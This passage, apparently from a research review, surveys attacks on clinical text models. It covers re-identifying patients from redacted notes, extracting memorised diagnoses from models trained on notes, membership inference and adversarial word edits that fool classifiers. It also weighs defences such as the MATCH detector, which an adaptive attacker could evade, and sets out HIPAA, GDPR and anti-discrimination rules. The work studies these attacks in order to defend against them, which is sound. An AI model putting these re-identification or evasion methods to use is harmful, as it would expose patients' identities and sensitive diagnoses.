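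The language models also redacted 414 items that the annotators had not marked. These initially counted as mistakes, but an expert checked 49 of them and found that all were genuine identifiers, including "TCH" (Texas Children's Hospital) and "Mark Wallace Tower".

The researchers then marked these terms everywhere they appeared in ten of the notes, which raised the number of marked identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. Sonnet's score on those notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output was no worse. The models and annotators had disagreed most on these ten notes, so the drop would be smaller in a typical sample.

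A hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date may together fit only one child, even though none of the newly found terms names a patient and "TCH" on its own fits thousands of children. A few such details were enough to match people in the Washington records.

### Matching redacted notes to patient profiles

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, measured the privacy of redacted notes by trying to identify the patients. They used records of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Each patient had a profile with up to 14 details, such as birth date, address, race and medical record number. One language model turned the note into a list of numbers, another did the same for each profile, and the system chose the profile whose numbers best matched the note's.

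The most effective of three redaction tools was a version of ClinicalBERT. After it masked more than 20% of the text, the re-identification system still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand. This is a stronger result than guessing a patient's trait, because each correct match links a note to a real person's record.

The 9% is also far above the 0.34% in the New York University study, but this attack used profiles with much more detail than six broad attributes, and the system could rank them instead of picking at random. The researchers also selected notes that were rich in identifiers. When they took each patient's first note instead, the system was right only 5% of the time. Selecting better notes and reading more of each one raised its accuracy on the training data to 90%. The 9% therefore applies only to notes selected for their identifiers, and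 to an attacker who already has the profiles and tens of thousands of similar notes for training.

About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes relied on ordinary details. In one case, age, gender and city of origin were enough to identify the patient because nobody else in the database shared all three.

A failed match does not prove that a note is safe. Some of the lightly masked notes that the system matched to the wrong person still contained an address, birth date or record number. A human attacker could have searched for the record number.

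### Is a trait hidden or only reversed?

A hospital could disrupt the first step of a linkage attack by removing clues to traits such as sex, but it is easy to misjudge whether this has worked. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, examined a way of measuring it. A language model guesses a person's trait with and without the text. If π is the probability it gives the true answer without the text, and *p* is the probability with it, the leakage score is

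*d* = (*p* − π) / (1 − π),

with negative results counted as zero. For example, if the text raises the probability that a patient is a woman from 0.5 to 0.8, and she is one, the score is 0.6. If the text lowers it to 0.1, the score is zero, as if the text revealed nothing.

The researchers replaced clues to a person's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". In 1,249 medical exam cases, this misled the model about the patient's sex 74% of the time. It also had the best average leakage score of the editing methods compared on those cases.

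But the swapped notes still contained information about the patient's sex. The model's AUC for sex was 0.18, so anyone who reversed its predictions would get an AUC of 0.82. Redacting the same clues hid more, because it brought the AUC to 0.74, which is closer to chance (0.5). When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. The tool that disguised the gender of bloggers had the same weakness.

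A privacy test can also measure the traits of the wrong person. In court judgments, the model's AUC for sex was 0.98 for the first person named but 0.32 for the others, because it tended to assign the first person's sex to everyone. Clinical notes that mention relatives and nurses could cause similar errors.

Switching to a different model also changed the conclusion in 124 of 504 comparisons between edited texts. In 119 of these, a difference became statistically clear or stopped being so, and in the other five it reversed direction. The audit used exam cases, court judgments and invented social media posts, not patients' notes. It tested only whether a model could guess traits and did not try to find anyone's name.

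### What trained models reveal

Hospitals that cannot share notes sometimes consider sharing models trained on them. Abdalla and colleagues studied the simplest kind of model, word embeddings, in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (2020). Word embeddings contain no sentences and represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. A first name and surname that often occur together get similar numbers.

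The researchers used 400,000 consultation notes in which invented names had already replaced the real ones. They treated the invented names as real and deleted 99% of them, to imitate de-identification software that misses a few. This left 1,054 separate first names and surnames. They then trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on the notes. When they paired the names with the most similar embeddings, 411 of the top 600 pairs (68.5%) were correct full names. The result depended heavily on how they trained the embeddings, and the worst setting produced only eight correct full names.

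Linking the names to diagnoses was much harder. The attack's top guess was right at most 8% of the time, and its top five included the right diagnosis at most 15% of the time. No real patient was named, and the method can reassemble only names that de-identification missed. Abdalla's group calls the actual risk small.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, had less success with a more advanced model. They put invented names into the MIMIC-III notes, trained BERT on them and tried to recover the diagnoses of 27,906 patients. In one test, they gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with" and measured how well each diagnosis completed it. The AUC was 0.614, compared with 0.926 for ranking diagnoses by how common they were. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes did not improve the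 result.

Lehman's group also trained a second classifier to read diagnoses from BERT's internal representations. It reached an AUC of 0.917 with the patient's name and 0.932 without it, so it had learned which diseases were common rather than who had them. The results were less clear when the model generated text. When a sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, but this could reflect how common the conditions were. The group warned that models designed to write text might memorise more.

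In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (June 2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues found serious leaks in Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, after training it on 378,035 family-medicine notes with the identifiers left in. All 26,948 patients had at least one sensitive item in their history, such as HIV, depression or an abortion. The researchers asked the model to write a note about a particular patient and checked whether it revealed the diagnosis.

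To separate memory from guesswork, they repeated the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data:

| What the attacker knows about the patient | Average AUC for sensitive diagnoses | Gain over patients not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts such as age, gender and occupation | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| Public facts, name and some medication | 0.593 | 0.024 |
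| Name, birth date, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.739 | 0.223 |

The details in the last row could all come from an appointment reminder. With them, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Almost 96% of the generated notes included at least one long passage copied from the patient's real notes, though 36% of the copied text was standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain".

The AUCs cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV. The model's positive HIV predictions were all correct in this test, but nearly half of the test patients had HIV. Among ordinary patients, who are much less likely to have HIV, false positives could outnumber true ones even if the false-positive rate were low.

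In this attack, the attacker starts with a named person and learns a diagnosis, the reverse of a linkage attack. This could expose the person to blackmail or discrimination. But the model was trained on identified notes, and the researchers acknowledge that removing identifiers beforehand might reduce the risk. The experiment is strong evidence against releasing a model trained on unredacted notes, but weaker evidence against releasing one trained on de-identified notes like those in MIMIC.

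### Was this patient's note in the training data?

A membership inference attack tests only whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models often fit their training examples better than new ones. In *De-identification is not always enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) ran such an attack on a billing classifier trained on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The attack had an AUC of 0.79 and an "advantage" of 0.47, which is the share of training notes it correctly flagged minus the share of other notes it wrongly flagged.

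For example, the attack might flag 70% of training notes and 23% of others. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate notes were in the training data, it would flag 700 of them and 22,770 other notes by mistake, so only 3% of the notes it flagged would be training notes. The attack would be much more useful to someone who had good reason to suspect that a note was in the training data.

The attacker must also already have the patient's note, and so usually knows who the patient is and what is wrong with them. The attack reveals something new only if being in the training data is itself informative, for instance because the classifier was trained on patients from a particular clinic. Removing names does little to prevent the attack, since it can rely on the rest of the text. Sarkar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar attack worked about equally well whether the training notes contained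 real names or substitutes.

### Who is most exposed?

De-identification also works less well for some demographic groups than for others, according to Ronaghi and colleagues, who cite research by Xiao and colleagues. Even a small difference could matter because a note may repeat a name. Suppose software catches 99% of the names typical of one group and 95% of those typical of another. If each patient's name appears three times and the errors are independent, the software misses at least one mention for about 3% of the first group's patients (1 − 0.99³) and 14% of the second's (1 − 0.95³).

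Some names are harder to spot because they are also ordinary words, such as "young", which caused this problem for Lehman and colleagues, and "May", which Palacios's group mentions. Software designed to avoid deleting useful text may leave such names in place. A missed name carries more risk if it is rare. Abdalla's group found that sensitive information was easier to connect to patients with rare names than to those with common ones.

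Editing can even make some patients easier to identify. The word lists that Duong's group used to disguise sex did not include the title "Mx." or newly coined pronouns. Those words would remain while "he" and "she" disappeared, so the few patients who use them would stand out more.

Patients from small groups are also at greater risk in a linkage attack, even if the software removes everyone's name equally well. If three people match the inferred traits, an attacker who picks one at random is 100 times more likely to be right than if 300 people match.

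However, attackers may infer the traits of some groups less accurately. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had a language model guess the traits of 1,057 ChatGPT users from their redacted conversations. The model mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A wrong guess would protect a patient from a correct match, but it could also lead an attacker to attribute the patient's medical history to somebody else.

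There is little direct evidence on how these effects combine in clinical notes. Palacios and colleagues could not compare groups because they never recorded the traits that define them, which were among the details being removed. Researchers could get around this by inserting invented names typical of different groups into otherwise identical notes and counting how often the software misses each group's names.

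## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Retraining a classifier on attacked text gives some protection against altered notes, but the best results are for short passages and the kinds of attack used in the retraining. Comparing a note with the patient's measurements catches many alterations but also wrongly flags many genuine notes. Attempts to hide patients' race or sex within a model have mostly left the trait detectable or made the model worse at its medical task.

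A defence can look better than it is if the attacker in the test does not know about it. Fatehi and colleagues found that their keyword filter worked perfectly against the words it had removed, but they did not test other words. Few tests on medical text include an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and searches for edits that get round it.

### Training on attacked text

In adversarial training, developers attack their own classifier and add the altered texts, with the correct labels, to the training data. Ideally the classifier would learn from the most damaging permitted edit of every text. Its parameters θ would then minimise

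Σᵢ max *L*(θ; *x′*, *y*ᵢ), with the maximum taken over all *x′* in *E*(*x*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the correct label for text *x*ᵢ and, as before, *E*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of the text and *L* is the loss. A clinical note has far too many possible edits to check, so developers settle for the ones their attack programs find.

Moradi and Samwald tried this in 2021 on the four BERT-type models they had attacked with typos and word swaps. After retraining on a mixture of clean and attacked text, the models scored 11.3 points higher under attack on average. That is a little over half of the roughly 20 points the attacks had cost them. The table shows the accuracy of Bio-ClinicalBERT at judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another:

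| Attacked text added to the training data | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 86.5% |
| Typos | 80.4% | 88.1% |
| Word swaps | 77.3% | 89.8% |
| Both | 80.9% | 90.8% |

Training on typos alone raised accuracy by 10.6 points in this test, which included both typos and word swaps. Better handling of typos cannot explain the whole gain. If it did, and the two kinds of attack had equal weight, accuracy on typos would have risen by about 21 points to over 90%, which is higher than the same model's accuracy on clean text. Training on typos must therefore have helped with word swaps too. But the test used the same four attack programs that had supplied the training examples, so it does not show how the models would handle a new kind of attack.

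Scores on clean text also rose, by 2.4 points on average. In medical imaging, adversarial training usually makes models less accurate on unaltered inputs, according to *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025). The attacked texts may have helped Moradi and Samwald's models by serving as extra training data. When training included both kinds of attack, the gain on clean text was largest (3.9 points) for the task with 675 training examples and smallest (2.3 points) for the one with 190,000, so a hospital with many notes to train on might gain less.

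The method can also teach a model to ignore medically important differences. This happens if the added texts include many swaps like the one from an "acute" to a "severe" heart attack but keep the original label. Preventing this would require clinicians to check the altered texts, which is slow and expensive.

Adversarial training did much less for complete discharge summaries. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, attacked a ClinicalBERT model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Their white-box attack used the model's gradients to choose replacement words. When the attack could change up to 16% of the words, adversarial training raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 43.5%. When it could change up to 4%, accuracy was slightly lower with the training (47.1%)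 than without it (48.3%). The two studies differ in task, text length and attack, so it is unclear why their results are so different. Wang's result is more relevant to hospitals because it comes from whole notes.

Recent work on general text suggests that a model needs several kinds of protective training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training against one attack often failed to protect against others. For example, models that had learned to resist word swaps could still be vulnerable to inserted sentences. The pathology classifier misled by three stray copies of "breast" had a similar weakness.

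Tamber's group trained a model against insertions by adding an unrelated sentence to a text and penalising the model if the score went up. The penalty was proportional to max(0, *s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*))², where *s*(*x*) is the original text's score and *s*(*x′*) is the altered text's. Combining this with other kinds of training could protect the model better than a single method, even against the attack that method was designed for.

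The same study shows that models can look much more robust than they are if the search for damaging edits is too small. Its own search tried 256 versions of a text at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 versions. Raja and Tuwani's attack on billing codes, by comparison, stopped after 30 typos.

### Masking words the model should ignore

Masking replaces certain words with a general marker so that a classifier cannot learn to depend on them. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, from May 2026, tested it on a model that labels research articles by type, such as "randomised controlled trial" or "case report". In half of the training articles, the researchers replaced the names of diseases, drugs, body parts and the like with markers such as "[DISORDER]", so that the model would rely on how a study was done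 and not on its topic.

They also tried gradient reversal, which trains a second classifier to predict an article's topic from the main model's internal numbers and adjusts the main model to make that prediction harder. Researchers often call this adversarial training too, but the adversary here is the second classifier, and the main model isn't trained on attacked text.

To test the models, the researchers replaced every disease, drug and similar term with a different one of the same type, for example changing "colorectal cancer" to "bladder cancer". They then deleted, inserted or swapped a few words at random.

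| Training | Attack success rate | F1 on original articles | F1 on altered articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.4% | 0.668 | 0.573 |
| Masking | 20.6% | 0.668 | 0.601 |
| Gradient reversal | 25.3% | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Both | 19.9% | 0.671 | 0.604 |

Masking accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding gradient reversal lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point and increased the training time from about 11 hours to 20.

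The success rate also makes the combined method look a little better than it is. It counts correct labels that the model lost but not wrong labels that it added, and the combined model assigned labels more freely. Its precision on altered articles was 0.637, compared with 0.649 for the standard model. F1 accounts for both kinds of error and still rose by 0.031, so the gain was real but modest. The researchers chose the edits in advance, without searching for ones that would fool the retrained models.

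Masking is much harder to apply to patients' notes. A classifier can identify a report as a trial without the name of the disease, but a billing classifier needs the disease to assign a code. If a developer masked disorders in the example note about the 58-year-old woman, "pneumonia" and "type 2 diabetes" would both disappear, along with the information needed to assign the two codes. Even for research articles, masking all the training articles instead of half reduced F1 to 0.661 on original text and 0.591 on altered text. In clinical notes, masking makes sense only for words that are irrelevant to the answer, such as mentions of relatives in a billing task.

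### Checking a note against the patient's measurements

Someone who can edit a discharge summary may not be able to change the heart rates and blood tests stored elsewhere in the record. Wang and colleagues built a detector called MATCH on this idea. They considered summaries especially exposed because outside dictation systems often produce them. MATCH works in three steps:

1. ClinicalBERT turns the summary into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for 90 vital signs and laboratory values from the patient's last 120 hours in hospital.
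2. Two small networks, trained only on unaltered records, convert the lists into a common form, so that a patient's summary and measurements end up close together.
3. MATCH calculates the distance between the two converted lists and flags the summary if the distance is above a threshold.

When the gradient-based attack could change up to 16% of the words, MATCH caught more than 60% of the altered summaries and wrongly flagged about 20% of the genuine ones. If attacks were rare, with say 100 altered summaries in 100,000, MATCH would catch about 60 of them but also flag about 19,980 genuine ones, so only about 0.3% of its warnings would be correct. It would be more practical where someone reviews the records anyway, as in an audit of expensive insurance claims.

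To compare MATCH with adversarial training, the researchers reversed the classifier's prediction whenever MATCH flagged a summary. This raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 40.7% to 52.5%, a bigger improvement than adversarial training achieved. But 52.5% is close to the 50% expected from guessing at random, and below the classifier's 67.2% on unaltered summaries. Reversing predictions also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. If MATCH flagged a fifth of unaltered summaries, regardless of whether the predictions were right, accuracy across all unaltered summaries would fall to about 60%.

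MATCH did better against an attack that used typos. With a spelling checker to filter out the most obvious cases, it caught nearly all the altered summaries with almost no false alarms. Clinicians often misspell words, but this attack added far more typos than usual. A few typos in well-chosen words would be harder to notice.

Neither attack was designed to evade MATCH. An attacker who knew about it could look for edits that change the prediction while keeping the distance below the threshold, and one with white-box access could use gradients to find them. MATCH also can't check many statements because it has nothing to compare them with. For example, the temperature chart doesn't show whether the patient has a husband, although it might contradict a version of the example note that no longer mentions a fever.

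### Removing race from a model's internal numbers

Redacted notes can still reveal a patient's race, so some researchers have tried to remove it from the numbers a model computes from the text. The simplest version works on word embeddings, also called word vectors. Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, used hand-picked words to find the directions in which the vectors differ by race or gender. They then removed that part from every word. With a single direction *b* of length 1, the new vector is

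*w′* = (*w* − ⟨*w*, *b*⟩*b*) / ‖*w* − ⟨*w*, *b*⟩*b*‖.

For example, if *b* is (1, 0) and a word's vector is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting its component along *b* leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing by the length of that vector, 0.8, gives (0, 1).

On MIMIC-III, this correction generally narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups of patients. It also improved predictions for some tasks, though not consistently. The correction changes how the model represents each word but not which words appear in a patient's notes, so a classifier can still learn what a word such as "sickle" suggests about race.

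A fixed correction is not enough for BERT-type models, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) used gradient reversal to reduce bias while training a BERT model on MIMIC-III notes. They also found racial bias in SciBERT. When given a sentence to complete about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", it filled in hospital as the destination for White patients and prison for Black patients.

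Zhang's group tested the models on 57 prediction tasks, including death in hospital and various diagnoses. They compared results by patients' gender, language, ethnicity and insurance, measuring how often the model predicted each condition, how many true cases it identified and how many patients without the condition it correctly ruled out. The ordinary model had statistically significant gaps for all four traits. Gradient reversal did not greatly reduce the number of gaps.

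A classifier trained later on the supposedly debiased numbers may still recover information about the trait. Even hiding race perfectly would not guarantee equal error rates. About 81% of the patients in the mortality data were White, and a model with no information about race can still do worse on patients whose illnesses or notes are less common in its training data.

*On the Difficulty of Disentangling Race in Representations of Clinical Notes* describes an attempt to put race in a separate component of a model's internal representation, so that doctors could decide when a prediction should take it into account. The researchers tested three methods on three BERT-type models, using notes from Black and White patients to predict eight common conditions. One method switched off parts of the network but found no combination that kept the medical content without revealing race. The other two,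 one of them gradient reversal, hid race to some extent but made the models significantly worse at predicting the conditions.

The researchers found this unsurprising in hindsight. If a medical concept is more common in one group's notes, a model that represents the concept also carries information about the group, and discarding the concept loses medical information. Their test of whether race was still detectable used only 100 patients, so small differences between the methods mean little. The loss of diagnostic performance, however, followed the same pattern in all three models.

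### Vectors that leave the summariser

Hospitals can also leak patients' traits through the vectors a language model computes while processing notes. A system that summarises notes may store these vectors for searching or monitoring, and people who are not allowed to read the notes may have access to the vectors. Liu and colleagues tried to remove race from these vectors in a Llama model that writes summaries of hospital stays.

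SurfaceLoRA applies gradient reversal to whichever vector the hospital plans to store. The researchers studied two such vectors, the model's internal state just before it starts writing and the average of its states over the whole input. After training, they trained new classifiers on the protected vectors to predict which of five racial categories the hospital had recorded. This is a more realistic test than reusing the classifier from training, because a real attacker could also adapt to the defence.

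The method worked on the vector it targeted. A simple classifier's accuracy was 20.3%, compared with 23.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20% for guessing. But accuracy with the averaged vector from the same protected model was still about 32%, and targeting that vector instead lowered it to 30.8% at best. Sex was even harder to hide. The defence lowered the accuracy of predicting it from 76.9% to 70.0% with the first vector, but only from 99.7% to 99.5% with the averaged vector.

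More training could also weaken the protection. A more flexible classifier predicted race from the targeted vector with 20.6% accuracy after 1,200 training steps and 22.8% after 2,000. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact model version it uses and the exact vector it stores.

The protected model's written summaries also still revealed race, even to a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs. The classifier identified race correctly 31.0% of the time from these summaries and 32.8% of the time from clinicians' own.

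Stronger settings appeared to solve the problem, but only to one kind of attacker:

| Version of SurfaceLoRA | Race predicted by a BERT-type classifier | Race predicted from word counts | Overlap with the medical terms in clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected setting | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0.163 |
| Ten times stronger, trained for longer | 21.3% | 28.7% | 0.030 |

The word counts show that the stronger version left information about race in the summaries, even after they had lost most of their medical content. Testing with only the BERT-type classifier would wrongly suggest that almost no information about race remained.

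Instructing the model to avoid cues about race did not help either. It barely lowered the word-count classifier's accuracy, from 33.5% to 33.1%. It also caused 46% of the summaries to include terms such as "race" or "racial identity", up from fewer than 0.1%.

### Hiding race or checking for bias

A hospital that wants fair predictions may need to know patients' race. Chen and colleagues also tried correcting a model's predictions after it had made them. Their goal was equalised odds, which requires

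Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a′*)

for both outcomes *y* and every pair of groups *a* and *a′*. Here *Ŷ* is the prediction, *Y* the true outcome and *A* the patient's group. For a mortality model, this means that it must catch the same share of deaths in every group and raise false alarms at the same rate.

The correction generally narrowed the gaps between groups more than debiased word vectors did, but it lowered the AUC. Suppose a model catches 80% of deaths among White patients and 60% among Black patients, and cannot catch more deaths among Black patients without too many false alarms. One way to equalise the rates is to drop a quarter of the warnings for White patients at random, which lowers their rate to 60% (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). Some White patients then lose a warning that might have helped them, and no Black patient benefits. Chen's group therefore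 advises talking to physicians and others affected before using such a correction.

The correction also requires each patient's recorded group, as does any check of whether it worked. Even SurfaceLoRA needs race labels to train the model to hide race. Deleting the race field from a hospital's records would therefore make it harder to protect patients and to audit the model. It is better to keep patients' own answers in a restricted file and remove race from the vectors that other people can see. The conflict between hiding race and auditing the model is harder to avoid when the field is blank for many patients, because the auditor then has to infer race from the notes, and hiding race more thoroughly makes that harder.

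Hiding a trait can also remove information that doctors want a model to use, much as attribute obfuscation and heavy redaction can delete medical facts from a note.

### Can a defence protect one group at another's expense?

A defence can lower an attack's overall success rate while making one group more vulnerable. Suppose a hospital has 900 notes from White patients and 100 from Black patients, and an attack succeeds on 40% of each group's notes. After retraining, it succeeds on 30% of the White patients' notes but 60% of the Black patients'. The overall rate falls to 33%, so anyone who checked only that figure would conclude that the defence had worked.

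There appears to be no direct evidence on whether this happens with clinical text. The closest evidence comes from Liu's group, who compared summary quality across five racial categories by scoring overlap with the clinicians' wording from 0 to 100. With the selected setting, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.40 points, about the same as without the defence (0.42). With the strongest setting, the average score fell by half but the gap was still only 0.59, so the loss was shared fairly evenly. However, the experiment concerned privacy and involved no attacks on the notes. Word overlap could also miss a serious difference, such as a model leaving out the main diagnosis more often for one group.

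The study of research articles shows that a defence can help some groups much more than others, though the groups in that study were types of article. Masking roughly halved the drop in F1 score for randomised trials, from 0.192 to 0.101, but the losses for case reports remained large under every kind of training.

Testing this properly on patients would take a lot of data. The test set in Chen's mortality experiment had 3,193 patients, but only 60 were Asian. If about 13% of them died, as in the training data, that is roughly eight deaths. One changed prediction would then shift the attack success rate for those patients by at least 12 percentage points, so researchers would probably have to combine records from several hospitals to tell a real difference from chance.

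## What do privacy, discrimination and safety rules require?

No US federal rule appears to require hospitals to test whether a classifier gives the same answer after someone alters a note. The EU has adopted a law that names adversarial examples, but the relevant duties start only in December 2027 for some medical systems and August 2028 for others. Rules already in force cover related problems, such as identifying patients, discriminating between groups and selling unsafe devices.

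### When does a note stop being protected?

HIPAA protects health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to identify one. A hospital can remove a note from that protection in two ways.

The first is Safe Harbor, under which the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier: names; places smaller than a state; dates other than the year, and ages over 89; phone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; email, web and IP addresses; vehicle and device identifiers; fingerprints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The list also covers relatives' identifiers, so the example note can keep "husband at bedside" but not the husband's name.

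Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge of a remaining risk. This condition is weaker than it sounds because, under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

The second route, Expert Determination, requires a qualified expert to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and to document the analysis. The expert considers who will receive the notes and what other information they could reasonably obtain. A classifier that infers a patient's borough is therefore directly relevant, although it usually is not under Safe Harbor.

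The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a person's data for as long as someone could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. It has no list of identifiers to remove.

| | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The listed identifiers are gone, and the hospital has no actual knowledge of a remaining risk | An expert finds that the risk is very small | Nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person |
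| Can race and sex stay in the note? | Yes | Yes, if the risk remains very small | Yes, if the person remains unidentifiable |
| Do advances in technology change the answer? | Rarely | Yes, when an expert reassesses the data | Yes |

The GDPR also separates anonymous data from pseudonymised data, in which identifiers have been replaced but a key can still link the records to patients. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) describes pseudonymised data as still fully subject to the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice qualified this in September 2025, holding that such data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone, though they remain personal data for the organisation that holds the key.

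HIPAA and the GDPR also treat inferred traits differently. If a hospital runs a race classifier on named patients' notes and stores the results, HIPAA protects them like the rest of the record. If a data broker runs the same classifier on notes de-identified under Safe Harbor, HIPAA does not protect the results, however accurate. Under the GDPR, a guess about an identifiable person is personal data whether a hospital or a broker makes it. Race and ethnicity, unlike sex, age and neighbourhood, belong to a specially protected category, and the Court of Justice has held that this protection applies even if the information is wrong.

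HHS changed the HIPAA privacy rule in November 2026, but the changes that Pennic (2026) describes in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* concern other matters, such as faster access for patients and sharing records with social services.

### Is Safe Harbor out of date?

Critics object that Safe Harbor requires removing listed identifiers instead of measuring risk. HHS wrote the list in 2000, long before language models could process millions of notes. Sex, race, diagnoses and the year of treatment can stay in the records, and the New York University study concluded that most of the re-identification risk came from details like these.

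The list may also miss patterns that only software can recognise. Hallaj's group cites research in which software matched heart tracings from the same person with 75% to 100% accuracy. The group calls this "pseudo-reidentification", because naming the person still requires a second dataset that includes their name.

Even the identifiers that Safe Harbor lists are hard to remove from free text. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) tested a new de-identification tool from Stanford. The tool correctly marked 88% of the identifiers in Stanford's own notes and 77% in notes from another institution, counting partial matches and wrong labels as misses. Measured by characters, it covered 99% and 95% of the identifying text. That is good performance, but Safe Harbor makes no allowance for the identifying text the tool misses.

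The case for keeping Safe Harbor is that researchers need the notes. Some diagnoses never appear in billing codes, and Posada and colleagues point out that notes also record complications after surgery and the reasons for prescribing a drug outside its approved use. Hospitals already tend to require a committee to approve access to notes, or to release only small extracts. With a fixed list, a hospital without its own statisticians at least knows what it has to remove. If every release needed an expert's assessment, small hospitals would probably share less.

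Hallaj and colleagues also think outsiders are very unlikely to re-identify research participants. They warn that stricter access through review committees causes delays and may exclude researchers who do not belong to a trusted institution.

Safe Harbor is a poor guarantee of privacy for notes that anyone can download, but it is easier to defend as a first step before controlled release. MIMIC's users promise not to re-identify anyone, which Safe Harbor does not require. HIPAA already requires a data use agreement for "limited datasets", which keep some identifiers. Extending that requirement to de-identified free text would answer part of the criticism without stopping research, although an agreement will not deter someone willing to break it.

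### Discrimination by decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most US hospitals. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to software. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) sets out three duties in section 92.210:

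- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of the protected traits.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025. All three apply to the hospital or insurer that uses the tool, even if another company built it.

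The rule covers AI that supports clinical decisions, including software that decides whether an insurer will approve a treatment, according to HHS's explanation in the Federal Register (2024). It does not cover automated medical coding, billing or fraud detection when these are unrelated to decisions about a patient's care. It therefore usually would not cover the billing classifiers in many of the attack experiments.

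The duty to identify tools is less clear for free text. A model with a field for sex plainly has an input that measures sex. The example note contains "58-year-old woman", so a model that reads it also receives her age and sex, but the rule does not mention free text. If the hospital redacts race and the model infers it from other words, the duty to identify tools probably does not apply, although the general ban still does.

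La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, criticise this gap because many well-known cases of bias involved models that never received the patient's race. They add that the rule may push developers to drop protected traits from their models even when including them would make the predictions fairer. HHS chose to judge discrimination through indirect clues case by case.

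The rule also leaves open which differences count as discrimination. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who die and 10% of survivors in each of two groups. If 20% of patients die in one group and 50% in the other, 67% of the model's warnings are correct in the first group and 89% in the second. When death rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise both its error rates and the share of its warnings that are correct. La Cava and colleagues want HHS to explain which errors matter legally. They also doubt HHS's estimate that an organisation could review all its tools in one hour, since experts took ten months to review a kidney formula with two variables.

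### Has the rule changed, and does anyone enforce it?

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS can no longer use them against a hospital whose model treats transgender patients differently, as van Aken's three mortality models did. The other provisions, including section 92.210, remain in force, according to the HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026).

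A second change affects race. Section 1557 relies partly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. In July 2026 HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. Under that doctrine, a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

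LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The wording of 92.210 has therefore not changed, but it is uncertain how HHS would treat a model that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients. This matters because La Cava's group, writing before the change, expected most lawsuits over such tools to concern unintended effects. Patients themselves may also sue under Section 1557, though the group was unsure whether such suits would be common or effective.

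HHS does not appear to have enforced 92.210 against a clinical AI tool in any public case. The American College of Radiology warned in 2025 that HHS's plans for enforcement had become less clear. The department does enforce Section 1557 in other areas. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations in admissions to Duke University's medical school.

Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what inputs their software uses. Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that HHS has dropped a requirement for developers of certified health software to publish "model cards", which describe how a predictive tool works. Epic, a large supplier of health record systems, has promised to keep providing this information, but smaller developers need not.

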